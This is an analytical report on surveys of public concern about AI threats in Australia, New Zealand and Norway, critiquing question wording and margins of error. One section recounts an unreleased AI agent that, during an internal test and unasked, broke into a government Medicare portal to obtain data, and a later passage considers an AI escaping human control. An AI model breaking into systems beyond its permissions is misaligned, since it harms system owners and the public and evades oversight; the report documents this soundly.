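*No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026) describes the three surveys that ANU's National Security College commissioned. The Social Research Centre, a polling organisation, questioned 6,013 adults on 12–25 November 2024, 6,049 on 14–28 July 2025 and 8,162 on 2–15 February 2026. It drew them from a panel it recruits at random by phone and post, and people without internet access could answer by telephone. These are therefore probability samples, unlike those of SARA and Minderoo. The college paid for the work itself, mostly with federal government money. It also trains security officials, so it has a professional interest in threats, but no obvious reason to want AI to rank first among them.

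The first survey opened by asking what the term "national security" brought to mind, and AI was not among the seven most common themes. Respondents mentioned terrorism (15%), borders (14%), the armed forces (12%) and cyber security (10%). The next questions included the list of threats, and AI attacks came first, with 74%.

In July 2025 AI attacks again ranked first, at 77%, ahead of a severe economic crisis (75%), disruption to critical supplies (74%), disinformation (73%) and foreign interference (72%). With about 6,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly two points, so AI's lead over an economic crisis is not secure. The lead is clearer in the strongest answer, as 40% of respondents called AI attacks a major threat and 30% said the same of an economic crisis. Only climate change, at 38%, came close to AI attacks.

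The rise from 74% to 77% may not be real, because the first survey labelled only the two ends of its five-point scale and the second labelled all five points. The figures for 14 of the 15 threats rose between the surveys, most by more than the figure for AI, which could reflect either the new labels or a more anxious public.

In February 2026 the college replaced the AI question with one about "a major cyberattack", which 78% of respondents rated a moderate or major threat. That leaves only two survey results on AI, both from before the incidents of 2026.

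### A risk assessment by the public

In July 2025 the college asked the public to assess threats as governments often do, by rating how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Respondents first rated all 15 threats. Each then saw five, chosen at random from those they hadn't called no threat at all, and said how likely each was within five years, how bad the consequences would be for Australia, and how prepared the country was. About 2,000 people answered for each threat, so the margin of error is around 2 points.

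The table shows eight of the 15 threats.

| Threat, July 2025 | Moderate or major threat (%) | At least "likely" (%) | "Very likely" or "almost certain" (%) | Major or catastrophic consequences (%) | Catastrophic only (%) | Not prepared or slightly prepared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attacks | 77 | 89 | 55 | 62 | 13 | 68 |
| Severe economic crisis | 75 | 85 | 45 | 76 | 18 | 56 |
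| Critical supply disruption | 74 | 87 | 43 | 64 | 14 | 58 |
| Disinformation | 73 | 89 | 54 | 51 | 8 | 60 |
| Climate change | 67 | 86 | 57 | 61 | 22 | 61 |
| Global pandemic | 61 | 67 | 26 | 62 | 14 | 34 |
| Terrorist attack | 59 | 67 | 28 | 56 | 15 | 40 |
| Foreign military attack | 42 | 45 | 19 | 80 | 36 | 54 |

Of the 15 threats, AI attacks ranked at or near the top for likelihood and last for preparedness, but in the middle for consequences. Most people expected major damage, and few expected a catastrophe. They seem to rate AI attacks as serious mainly because they think such attacks are probable. By contrast, they thought a foreign military attack was the least likely threat and the most damaging.

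The college's risk matrix plots the average likelihood of each threat against its average consequence. With the four answers to each question scored from 1 to 4, AI attacks average about 2.7 on both scales, almost the same as climate change. Respondents rated an economic crisis a little less likely (2.5) and a little worse (2.9). A military attack is far from the other threats on the matrix, at 1.7 for likelihood and 3.1 for consequence.

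Averages like these hide the fear of catastrophe because they treat a catastrophic outcome as only four times as bad as a minor one. On that scale, a military attack is about 15% worse than an AI attack. If each step on the scale were ten times as bad as the one below, a military attack would be more than twice as bad as an AI attack. A matrix like this is a good guide to the shocks people expect, but it poorly measures how much weight they would give a small chance of disaster.

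### The least prepared

Only 4% of respondents thought Australia was very or fully prepared for AI attacks, the lowest figure for any threat. The highest was 18%, for both a pandemic and a terrorist attack. For AI attacks, another 28% chose "moderately prepared", 39% "slightly" and 28% "not prepared at all".

Respondents probably knew little about the country's defences, and only 35% considered themselves knowledgeable about national security. Medcalf and colleagues point out that confidence was highest for dangers that Australia had recently faced. People had seen the country get through Covid but not a large AI attack, so the low score may partly reflect how new the threat was. But participants in eight focus groups in November 2025 also gave reasons for doubt. They mentioned recent data breaches and thought the technology was moving faster than the government could regulate it.

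Only about a third of the ANU respondents answered "moderately prepared" or better, whereas Pew found earlier in 2025 that 65% of Australians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions concern different tasks, and even good rules will not stop a criminal abroad who ignores them.

### Did 89% think an attack more likely than not?

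An ANU questionnaire asked how likely various threats were within five years. For AI attacks, 11% of respondents chose "unlikely", 34% "likely", 29% "very likely" and 26% "almost certain", the only four answers offered. ANU's press release *Two in three Australians worried about national security* (2026) says that between 85% and 89% of respondents considered six threats, including AI attacks, "more likely than not" within that period. Australian Security Magazine's *Two in three Australians worried about national security, ANU study finds* repeats the phrase, which also appears in the college's own report, but the questionnaire did not use it.

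The paraphrase "more likely than not" is defensible because it matches the dictionary meaning of "likely". Saying that the 89% thought an attack was possible would be too weak, since someone who thought it possible but improbable could choose "unlikely". But the scale had one answer for a low chance, three for a high one and none in between, so a respondent who put the chance at 30% may have found "unlikely" too dismissive and chosen the next answer up.

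The answers about a foreign military attack suggest that many people did this. Taken literally, they mean that 45% of those asked thought such an attack on Australia was more likely than not by 2030. Yet war was among the topics the focus groups discussed least, and two groups never raised it. The share who chose "very likely" or "almost certain" is more reliable evidence of what people really expect. It was 55% for AI attacks and 19% for a military attack.

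Some other figures also don't match the charts. The college's report says in one place that 82% thought AI attacks likely, but the three answers in its chart add up to 89%. The press release says 43% thought a military attack would be catastrophic, but 43% is the share who expected "major" consequences, and 36% chose "catastrophic".

It is also unclear what counts as an attack. One woman in the focus groups said her husband had lost about $60,000 to an AI scam on Facebook that famous people seemed to be promoting. If scams count, AI attacks were already happening and the correct answer was "almost certain", which only a quarter of respondents chose. The others may have pictured something larger, or may not have thought of scams as a threat to Australia.

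### Little difference between states

People in the thinly populated Northern Territory seem at first to be much more worried about AI than other Australians.

| State or territory | Respondents | AI attacks a moderate or major threat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Territory | 33 | 89 |
| Queensland | 1,191 | 80 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 150 | 80 |
| South Australia | 522 | 78 |
| New South Wales | 1,849 | 77 |
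| Victoria | 1,554 | 76 |
| Tasmania | 178 | 75 |
| Western Australia | 564 | 75 |

Medcalf and colleagues write that differences between jurisdictions in their survey "are not statistical noise", but noise could explain the differences on AI. The territory had only 33 respondents, so each one accounts for 3 percentage points, and the margin of error on the 89% is at least 10 points either way. Medcalf and colleagues advise treating the territory's results as preliminary. Without the territory, the gap between the highest and lowest figures is about 5 points. That is only just larger than chance would produce between Queensland and Western Australia, even before allowing for the number of possible comparisons.

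Concern about other threats varied more by region than concern about AI attacks. In Tasmania, 63% of people considered a crime wave a serious threat, compared with 33% in the Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra. Concern about climate change ranged from 62% in Queensland to 80% in the capital territory. People in the capital territory were also the least worried about national security in general, but they worried about AI attacks as much as other Australians. Location may matter so little to concern about AI attacks because an attack over the internet can reach every part of the country equally well.

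### An attack needs an attacker

The item on the list read "the use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people or businesses". This describes AI as a weapon that a person, a gang or a foreign state uses against a chosen target. ANU Reporter, the university's magazine, summarised the finding as concern about the "weaponisation" of AI. None of the 15 threats described an AI system that does harm without anyone intending it.

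A respondent who feared losing control of AI therefore had no item that matched that fear. Such people may have picked this one because only it mentioned AI, but the focus groups suggest that most respondents were thinking of crime. Participants talked about cloned voices of relatives, faked videos of celebrities, phishing emails and false news. One older man went further, saying of AI that "we've got no idea what it's capable of". Medcalf and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have had ordinary cyber threats in mind, and note that cyberattacks also topped the Lowy Institute's list of threats in 2025.

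The 77% is therefore poor evidence of how Australians see catastrophic risk from advanced AI. SARA's respondents worried most about AI that acts unsafely and against human values. The ANU result doesn't contradict this, because SARA's questions were about how AI systems behave and ANU's were about the people who use them. A government could respond to the ANU result by spending more on police and cyber defence, but that would do little about the danger that most worried SARA's respondents.

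### The country and oneself

Fewer Australians worry about AI attacks on themselves than on their country. The Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, added questions about AI to its annual cybercrime survey in July and August 2024. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan 2026) analyses the answers of 6,292 adult internet users from a mix of random and volunteer panels. Of these, 51.5% were worried about someone using AI to harm them, 49.7% were worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI, and 18.7% thought they were likely to become a victim of such a crime within 12 months.

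Together with the ANU figures, these suggest that Australians fear for the country but feel fairly safe themselves, though much of that contrast comes from how the questions were asked. Someone who thinks AI attacks are a moderate threat to Australia counts towards the 77%, but someone equally worried about herself might choose "neither agree nor disagree", as a quarter of Voce and colleagues' respondents did. The likelihood questions also covered five years for the country but only one for the individual. If a person's chance of becoming a victim is 10% a year, it is about 41% over five years. And in a country of more than 25 million people, an attack on some Australian is far more likely than an attack on any particular one, so people can consistently expect the first and not the second.

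Two questions within the criminology survey allow a fairer comparison. For each of 18 misuses of AI, the survey asked whether it was common in Australia and whether it was likely to target the respondent or someone they knew.

| Misuse of AI, 2024 | Common in Australia (%) | Likely to target me or someone I know (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking someone's location | 52 | 46 |
| Fake videos of public figures | 50 | 39 |
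| Impersonating someone to trick their contacts | 44 | 39 |
| Cracking passwords | 43 | 45 |
| Writing code for hacking and malware | 39 | 39 |

The gap disappears for passwords and hacking, and is widest for fake videos of public figures, where most people are not the obvious victims. The personal figures are higher than they would be for the respondent alone because they include "someone I know", but the comparison still suggests a much smaller gap between country and self than 77% against 51.5%.

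The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Australians fear wave of AI crime* reports that older people were less likely to think these crimes were common but more worried about becoming victims. In the ANU survey, women rated AI attacks on the country as more serious and more likely than men did, but in the criminology survey, men were more likely to think that several kinds of AI crime would target them or people they knew. People who used more than three AI apps worried less than others, perhaps because they were confident or because worried people avoid the apps.

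Voce and colleagues think respondents probably overestimate their own risk, but this is hard to establish because victims seldom know whether a criminal used AI. Roy Morgan (2026), which does the fieldwork for the cybercrime survey, reports that 45.1% of computer users experienced cybercrime in the 12 months before the 2025 survey, down from nearly 48% a year earlier. For 18.7% of people to become victims of AI-enabled crime in a year, about two in five cybercrime victims would have to suffer one, which may be too many for 2024 but isn't absurd.

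### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government system without being told to. OpenAI was running an internal test in which an unreleased model looked up information on public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. This happened between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

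According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files.

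OpenAI's security team, which was reviewing past tests, had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

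Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. His government set up a taskforce that will also consider whether anyone broke the law.

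A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had reached data on at least five federal and state websites. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had found another intrusion, in New South Wales, the week before the hearing and reported it within 48 hours.

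The ANU question does not describe this case, because OpenAI did not use AI to attack anyone and the target was a government agency, not a person or a business. The agent broke in to get data for answering a question about health spending. The breach is closer to what SARA's respondents feared, though on a very small scale. The model was unreleased, so no Australian had chosen to use it, and no Australian rule about how people use AI would have prevented the breach.

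In 2025 the public thought Australia was poorly prepared, and that view now looks well founded. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion, and the warning then took more than a week to reach the people responsible for AI safety.

### Has the breach changed opinion?

A search found no Australian polls taken after 24 September. The nearest is an August 2026 survey by the polling firm JWS Research, cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In the survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure. By then, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the American company Hugging Face was public, but the Medicare breach was not.

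No poll has measured the public's reaction, so the only evidence comes from politicians and the press. The Straits Times reports that the breach dominated headlines and fuelled concern about AI in a country that prizes Medicare. The deputy prime minister and the head of the parliamentary committee both called it "utterly unacceptable". Their words are weak evidence of what voters think, because politicians had their own reasons to be angry after OpenAI embarrassed the government.

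Australians do change their minds about threats after a shock. The share who rated a terrorist attack a moderate or major threat rose from 59% in July 2025 to 72% in February 2026, two months after the attack at Bondi in Sydney, the country's deadliest. But people who judge the Medicare breach by the harm it did may well be unconcerned, because it hurt nobody and Australians are used to much larger thefts of data. In 2022 hackers took the details of 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus and 9.7 million of the health insurer Medibank. In 2024 a breach at MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, exposed the personal and health information of 12.9 million people.

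Some people may also blame AI companies and trust them less, although in SARA only 23% trusted them to make AI safe even before the breach. Others may blame the government, which missed the intrusion and then overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half. The government waited two weeks after the email to disclose the breach, and in the ANU survey of July 2025, 53% already thought it told the public too little about threats.

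The simplest test would be to repeat the July 2025 AI question on the same panel, but the headline figure has little room to rise from 77%. A change would show more clearly in the shares who called AI attacks a major threat (40%) or expected catastrophic consequences (13%). The college would also need to add a question about AI systems that cause harm without an attacker. Otherwise, respondents thinking of Medicare would have to give the same answer as those thinking of scams.

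## New Zealand: a small and remote country assesses the threat

In early 2026, 81% of New Zealanders called emerging technology such as AI a real threat to security within 12 months. New Zealand has about a fifth of Australia's population and is more than a thousand kilometres from Australia, its nearest large neighbour. If distance made AI feel like somebody else's problem, New Zealanders should be among the most likely to feel that way.

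### The question

Ipsos' *2026 National Risks Public Survey* (2026) is the fourth in a series that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet commissions to inform its work on national risks. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online between 15 February and 15 March 2026, before that summer's AI incidents. About four-fifths came from online panels. The rest responded to advertisements in apps and on websites in return for rewards such as extra lives in a game. These advertisements reach people who would never join a panel, but they do not produce a probability sample. Ipsos weighted the results by region, ethnicity and gender, but not by age or education.

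Respondents first wrote what "national security" brought to mind. Most wrote about protection, safety or foreign threats, and 12% mentioned cyber security. As in the Australian survey on national security, AI was not among the common answers.

They then saw 18 threats, one at a time and in random order, and rated how real each was for the next 12 months. One was New Zealand's or New Zealanders' "security being affected by emerging technology", with artificial intelligence, deep fakes and autonomous weapons as examples. In 2026, 31% called this a "very real" threat and 51% a "somewhat real" one (81% in total, due to rounding). It ranked fourth, behind organised crime, hacking and disinformation.

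The Australian item described somebody using AI to attack people or businesses. The New Zealand item does not require an attacker, so respondents could also have been thinking of losing control of AI. It also does not specify how severe the harm would be, so others could have had a faked video of a politician in mind. The 81% therefore does not measure how many New Zealanders fear a catastrophe from AI.

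### A 14-point jump and a new example

| Emerging technology | Respondents | Real threat within 12 months (%) | Real threat within 10 years (%) | Confident in government agencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,148 | 61 | 69 | 46 |
| 2023 | 2,370 | 64 | 71 | 47 |
| 2024 | 1,172 | 78 | 81 | 43 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 81 | 82 | 33 |

The 12-month figure rose by 14 points between 2023 and 2024. The margin of error on that change is about 3.1 points, so chance cannot explain it. The 3-point rises before and after are both within their margins of error of about 3.4 points, so the data are consistent with a single jump and no other change.

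The item's wording changed at the same time. Ipsos' *2024 National Risks Public Survey* (2024) added "artificial intelligence" to the item's examples, which had previously been only deep fakes and autonomous weapons. The 2024 charts still use a short label without AI, so anyone reading only those could miss the change.

Something specific to technology changed between 2023 and 2024, either in the world or in the questionnaire. A general rise in anxiety does not explain the result, because the other 15 threats in the 2024 survey rose by an average of less than half a point from 2023. The largest rise among them was 7 points, for armed conflict with another country.

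Both explanations are plausible. Chatbots were spreading quickly, and people who had used one may have taken the threat more seriously. But the Ipsos AI Monitor found that nervousness about AI products had already jumped worldwide by mid-2023 and then levelled off, while the New Zealand item barely moved between 2022 and 2023. One would expect this if respondents had AI worries that the old wording did not bring to mind. The comparison is loose because the two series have different questions and fieldwork dates. Giving half the 2024 sample the old wording would have separated the two causes. Without that test, nobody can divide the 14 points between them, and the 17-point rise from 2023 to 2026 is not a reliable measure of growth in concern about AI.

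Concern in 2026 was also unusually even across demographic groups. Emerging technology was the only one of the ten highest-ranked threats on which no group differed significantly from the population. In 2024, concern had been 70% in Canterbury and 86% in the rest of the South Island. Neighbouring regions have no obvious reason to disagree so much about technology, so that gap was probably chance.

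### As real now as in ten years

Asked about the next ten years, 82% called emerging technology a real threat, the third-highest share. Organised crime and hacking were both at 83%, so the order of the top three means little. The change since 2022 is more informative, as emerging technology rose from eighth to third by 2026 on the ten-year question, among the 14 threats with figures for both years.

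The gap between the two time horizons has also narrowed. In 2022, the share of people who saw a real threat within ten years was 8 points higher than the share who saw one within a year. By 2026, the difference was 1 point. The threat has become psychologically closer in time. The new example may also have contributed, since AI, unlike autonomous weapons, was already on people's phones in 2024.

The answers on other threats suggest that people weren't estimating probability when they called a threat "real". Anything that happens in the next 12 months also happens in the next ten years, so the ten-year figure should never be lower. But it was lower for organised crime (83%, against 86% for 12 months), hacking, disinformation, and a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but people estimating likelihood should have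 given clearly higher figures for a period ten times as long. Ipsos refers to the results as perceived likelihood, but people may have taken "real" to mean something closer to "already here and worth worrying about".

Among people under 30, 72% saw emerging technology as a real threat within ten years, 10 points below the population as a whole. They were also less worried about organised crime and hacking, so the gap seems to reflect a general difference in outlook rather than a particular ease with AI.

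### Little confidence in the agencies

Ipsos also asked how confident people were that government agencies could protect the country and respond effectively if each threat occurred. For emerging technology, 33% were confident (5% very and 28% somewhat). Confidence was lower only for a nuclear, biological or chemical attack, at 30%. Australians similarly thought their country was less prepared for AI attacks than for any other threat.

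Confidence about emerging technology fell by 10 points from 2024, more than for any other threat and well beyond the margin of error on that change, which is about 4 points. But confidence also fell for each of the other 15 threats with trend data, by an average of nearly 7 points. Roughly two-thirds of the fall on emerging technology therefore looks like part of a wider loss of faith in the agencies. The remaining 3 points or so could be specific to technology or could be noise.

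In 2024, a random third of the sample, 389 people, answered further questions about who was responsible for dealing with emerging technology and who had the means to do so.

| Emerging technology, 2024 | Responsible (%) | Well resourced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand government | 82 | 55 |
| Government agencies | 81 | 47 |
| Global organisations | 58 | 43 |
| New Zealand's foreign partners | 53 | 41 |
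| New Zealand individuals | 48 | 17 |
| Overseas businesses | 46 | 32 |

New Zealand has no frontier developer, so overseas businesses include every company that trains frontier models. Yet fewer respondents held those businesses responsible for protecting the country than held individual New Zealanders responsible, though the gap is well within the margin of error. Respondents may not have had AI companies in mind, because the item also covers weapons and deep fakes. They may also have taken "responsibility to protect New Zealand" to mean a government's duty to its citizens, which no foreign company has in the same way.

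Even so, overseas businesses scored higher on AI than on any of the other five risks for which Ipsos asked the question; the figure for an attack on infrastructure was 22%. Some respondents evidently saw that the technology comes from companies abroad. Respondents gave the job to their own government, but fewer thought it well resourced for AI (55%) than for any of the other risks, which included tsunamis and severe weather.

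### Does being small make people feel like a target?

Ipsos asked some of the people who called a threat "very real" to explain why in their own words, then grouped the answers. One reason they gave was that New Zealand is small and vulnerable to attacks. In 2026 this was among the three most common reasons for eight of the 18 threats, but not for emerging technology.

The table shows results for seven threats, with the number of respondents in brackets. Where smallness was not among the top three reasons, the published figures give only an upper limit.

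| Threat | Smallness as a reason, 2024 (%) | Smallness as a reason, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on critical infrastructure | 30 (94) | 35 (74) |
| Illegal activity in New Zealand waters | not asked | 28 (77) |
| Competition between countries | 14 (89) | 24 (70) |
| Violent conflict between groups in New Zealand | 31 (96) | 23 (72) |
| Attack on satellites and other space assets | not asked | 23 (71) |
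| Breach of the borders | 30 (92) | 18 or less (70) |
| Emerging technology | 10 (98) | 23 or less (76) |

Only 76 of the roughly 310 people who called emerging technology a very real threat in 2026 gave reasons, so the 35% figure for infrastructure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In 2024, the country's small size was the most common reason people gave for seeing border breaches as a threat. It was not in the top three in 2026, but even that change could be due to chance because the samples are so small.

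New Zealanders who fear emerging technology mostly do not think their country's size is the problem. In 2024, 10% of them cited its smallness as a reason for their worry, compared with 30% of those worried about infrastructure. This 20-point gap is well above its margin of error of about 11 points. The 2026 figures point the same way but are not enough on their own to establish the difference.

The main reason respondents gave was technological advance, cited by 66% in 2026. 27% said the threat was already visible or had happened before, and 23% mentioned cyber crime. "Technological advance" explains little, since it comes close to repeating the question, but it does suggest that people saw the danger in the technology itself. Few said that New Zealand was an easy target, a reason they did give when asked about power and water systems.

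One explanation is that smallness matters when an attacker chooses among targets. An illegal fishing fleet will prefer waters with few patrol boats, whereas a new technology arrives in every country at once. This explanation fits most of the table, but not the survey's results on hacking. Hackers also choose their targets, yet smallness was not among the top three reasons for fearing them. People may see smallness as a weakness mainly where the country has something physical to guard and too few people to guard it.

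People with no confidence at all in the agencies were asked what would make them more confident, and those asked about emerging technology again rarely mentioned New Zealand's size. In 2026, 4% of them (two of 55 people) answered that the country was too small or isolated or lacked the resources, compared with 23% of those asked about armed conflict. The most common suggestion for emerging technology was better technology and cyber security (21%).

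These questions don't measure whether anyone feels protected by distance. People who think AI won't harm New Zealand because it is remote would have called the threat unreal, but Ipsos did not ask those who gave that answer for their reasons. There cannot be many such people, since only 19% said that emerging technology was "not much of a real threat" or "not a real threat at all" within 12 months, and they may have had other reasons, such as thinking the danger is exaggerated everywhere.

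### Safer from war than from hackers

Ipsos also surveys about 30 countries each year for the Halifax International Security Forum, a defence and security conference. The New Zealand report compares its results for five threats with the averages from that survey.

| Real threat within 12 months | New Zealand, early 2026 (%) | Average of all countries, late 2025 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
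| Hacking into information systems | 85 | 76 | +9 |
| Nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world | 77 | 69 | +8 |
| Terrorist attack in the country | 71 | 65 | +6 |
| Violation of one's own or family's safety | 48 | 60 | −12 |
| Armed conflict with another country | 36 | 53 | −17 |

There is no international figure for emerging technology, so the comparison can't show whether New Zealanders worry about it more than other people do. They are much less likely than average to expect a war involving their country, which is unsurprising given that it has no land borders, but more likely than average to see a real threat from hacking, which can reach them from anywhere. If AI is more like hacking than like an invasion, their distance from other countries probably does little to reassure them about it.

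The comparison has weaknesses. The New Zealand figures come from a separate survey, conducted four or five months later with a different mix of questions. The Halifax survey also covered New Zealand, and that result would have been a better match. Ipsos also gives the size of the Halifax sample as 23,586 in one place and 18,077 in another. Differences between the surveys are unlikely to fully explain the gaps of 12 and 17 points, but they might explain the 6-point gap on terrorism.

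### Planning for the worst

*Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, by Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, reports on a July 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealand adults. Its two questions were about global catastrophic risks, whereas the government's survey covers threats of every size. Two-thirds (66%, with a margin of error of 3 to 4 points) wanted the government to make specific plans for extreme risks, and 60% wanted a dedicated commission or agency to monitor them.

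About a quarter of respondents were neutral or unsure on each question, and between 8% and 15% were opposed. Judging by the totals, the 8% probably opposed the plans and the 15% the agency. If so, 89% of people who took a side wanted plans and 80% wanted an agency. Support for the agency may be lower because some people want plans but not another public body.

The researchers then tested which traits predicted support, holding the others constant. Older, better educated and richer people were more likely to support planning, as were people who trusted scientists. Trust in scientists also predicted support for the agency, and Kerr and colleagues describe it as the most consistent predictor. They found no significant differences by gender, ethnicity or political orientation. In the World Risk Poll of 2019, people in countries with more trust in scientists expected less harm from AI. The two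 findings are compatible, since someone who trusts scientists may find a technology less frightening and also take scientists' warnings about rare disasters seriously.

Neither question is about AI alone. The researchers count uncontrolled AI among the catastrophic risks, along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, volcanic eruptions and solar storms, but a respondent worried only about volcanoes could support both proposals. Disaster planning is also familiar in a country with frequent earthquakes. In the 2024 government survey, more people saw severe weather (92%) and earthquakes (88%) as real threats than emerging technology (78%). The 66% shows that the public is open to planning for extreme events, but it is unknown how much of that support would remain if the plans covered only AI.

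The questions also left out cost. Kerr and colleagues, who advocate a national strategy and a dedicated agency, suggest using citizens' assemblies to find out how people would weigh this planning against other demands on the government.

### Would an island be any safer?

Some researchers think remoteness could help New Zealand survive a global disaster. Kerr and colleagues write that its position makes it one of the countries most likely to endure "certain global catastrophes". The case is strongest for nuclear winter. In a large nuclear war, soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, far from New Zealand. The surrounding ocean would soften the cooling, and the country normally produces much more food than its people eat.

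Kerr and colleagues argue that New Zealand's geography will help only if the government invests in resilience beforehand. The country has plenty of food in peacetime, but its farms run on imported fuel, so it could struggle to grow and transport food if tankers stopped coming.

Distance protects against nuclear winter because soot and fallout thin out as they spread and nobody steers them towards the survivors. A pandemic needs carriers, and an island can close its borders to them, as New Zealand did in 2020. Whether remoteness would also protect against an AI catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe happened.

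If AI helped to start a nuclear war or design a virus, New Zealand would keep whatever advantage it has against wars and viruses, because AI's involvement would not change the physics of the disaster. This part of the argument therefore carries over to AI, and it could matter a good deal. As an illustration, if a third of the catastrophic risk from AI came from war or disease, and distance halved New Zealand's losses in those cases, its expected losses from AI would be about a sixth lower than without that protection.

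Distance offers almost no protection against harm that travels through computer networks. OpenAI's agent reached Australia's Medicare portal from overseas. New Zealand could in theory cut its undersea cables, much as it closed its airports. But someone would have to recognise the danger in time, the country would immediately lose its banking and trade links, and any dangerous model that people had already downloaded would remain.

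A collapse of infrastructure overseas could even make remoteness a disadvantage. If AI-enabled attacks stopped ports and refineries in Asia, New Zealand would run short of fuel, medicines and spare parts without being attacked itself. Among New Zealand survey respondents who saw a very real threat of losing access to critical goods, a quarter cited the country's reliance on trade.

The argument is weakest for the scenario that most concerns people who write about existential risk, in which a very capable AI system escapes human control and acts against human interests. Unlike soot, a system pursuing a goal might seek out the places it had missed, if the people there could interfere with it or had resources it could use. A system indifferent to a few million people on distant islands might leave them alone, but they would still be in danger if its activities damaged the climate or the food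 supply everywhere. At best, distance would give them more time, which would help only if somebody could use it to stop the system. The people best placed to do that would be in the countries with frontier developers, where the disaster would probably have begun.

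## Norway: asking a small, rich country about superintelligence

Norway has fewer than six million people and no frontier developer, and in the 2021 World Risk Poll Norwegians were among the world's most hopeful about AI. In March 2025, a Norwegian researcher asked people what they thought of companies' plans to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. About one in four liked the idea. The researcher came closer than New Zealand's pollsters did to asking about an AI system that escapes human control.

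### One in four in favour

The survey comes from Consumption Research Norway (SIFO), a research institute at OsloMet university in Oslo, and the Research Council of Norway paid for it. *På vei mot et superintelligent, syntetisk og robotstøttet hverdagsliv* (Slettemeås, 2025) reports that the polling company Norstat questioned 1,005 people aged 15 to 80 online between 3 and 11 March 2025. Norstat drew them at random, within quotas, from what Slettemeås calls a probability panel. The margin of error for the whole sample is about 3 percentage points.

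Respondents read that AI agents can carry out complex but specialised tasks on their own. They then read that technology companies want to develop "superintelligence" so that AI can do more varied tasks, and that the companies believe it will surpass human intelligence within a few years. Respondents rated how they felt about this on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. The description leaves out most of what makes superintelligence controversial. It doesn't mention losing control, and "more varied tasks" could also describe an improved AI office assistant.

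| Group | Respondents | Positive (%) | Neither (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,005 | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| Men | 509 | 29 | 38 | 32 |
| Women | 496 | 18 | 45 | 37 |
| 15–17 | 46 | 32 | 43 | 25 |
| 18–29 | 189 | 32 | 33 | 35 |
| 30–39 | 178 | 22 | 48 | 30 |
| 40–49 | 163 | 27 | 41 | 31 |
| 50–59 | 169 | 27 | 45 | 29 |
| 60–80 | 260 | 14 | 40 | 46 |

More people were negative than positive, and the 11-point gap is well above its margin of error of about 5 points. Men were more positive than women. Age made little difference between 30 and 59, but people over 60 were much more negative than everyone else. The figures for teenagers are rough, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, because only 46 teenagers responded.

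The largest group, 41%, chose "neither". The published charts show no "don't know" answer, so this group probably includes people who saw both good and bad sides, people who didn't care and people who didn't know what superintelligence was. Of those who took a side, 59% were negative.

### Three questions about losing control

On another question about control over AI, 72% of the same respondents were worried that AI would take more and more control over people's lives. The item added that people would become more dependent, "deskilled" or "stupid", and vulnerable if the AI stopped working. This describes dependence on AI rather than a takeover by superintelligent machines, which people usually fear because they think the machines will work too well. A respondent could truthfully say she was very worried just because she could no longer find her way without a phone.

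Another question was whether the race between the United States and China to lead in AI could make AI get out of control. Two-thirds (66%) thought so to a large extent, and 9% thought so to a small extent or hardly at all.

The third and most direct question asked respondents how much they feared that AI would be an existential threat to humanity. Before answering, they read that experts, including Elon Musk, had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and that people had feared losing control of superintelligent machines, with catastrophic consequences for humanity and the planet. Half feared an existential threat to a large extent, 28% chose "neither" and 23% feared it little.

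The table gives the share who answered "to a fairly large" or "very large" extent, with two other items for comparison.

| Item, March 2025 | All (%) | Neither (%) | Men (%) | Women (%) | 18–29 (%) | 60–80 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks | 80 | 15 | 77 | 85 | 69 | 91 |
| Worried that AI makes people dependent and vulnerable | 72 | 19 | 68 | 77 | 69 | 78 |
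| US–China race could make AI get out of control | 66 | 25 | 66 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Western democracies should step up their AI effort | 56 | 34 | 60 | 53 | 42 | 68 |
| Fear AI as an existential threat | 50 | 28 | 44 | 55 | 44 | 57 |

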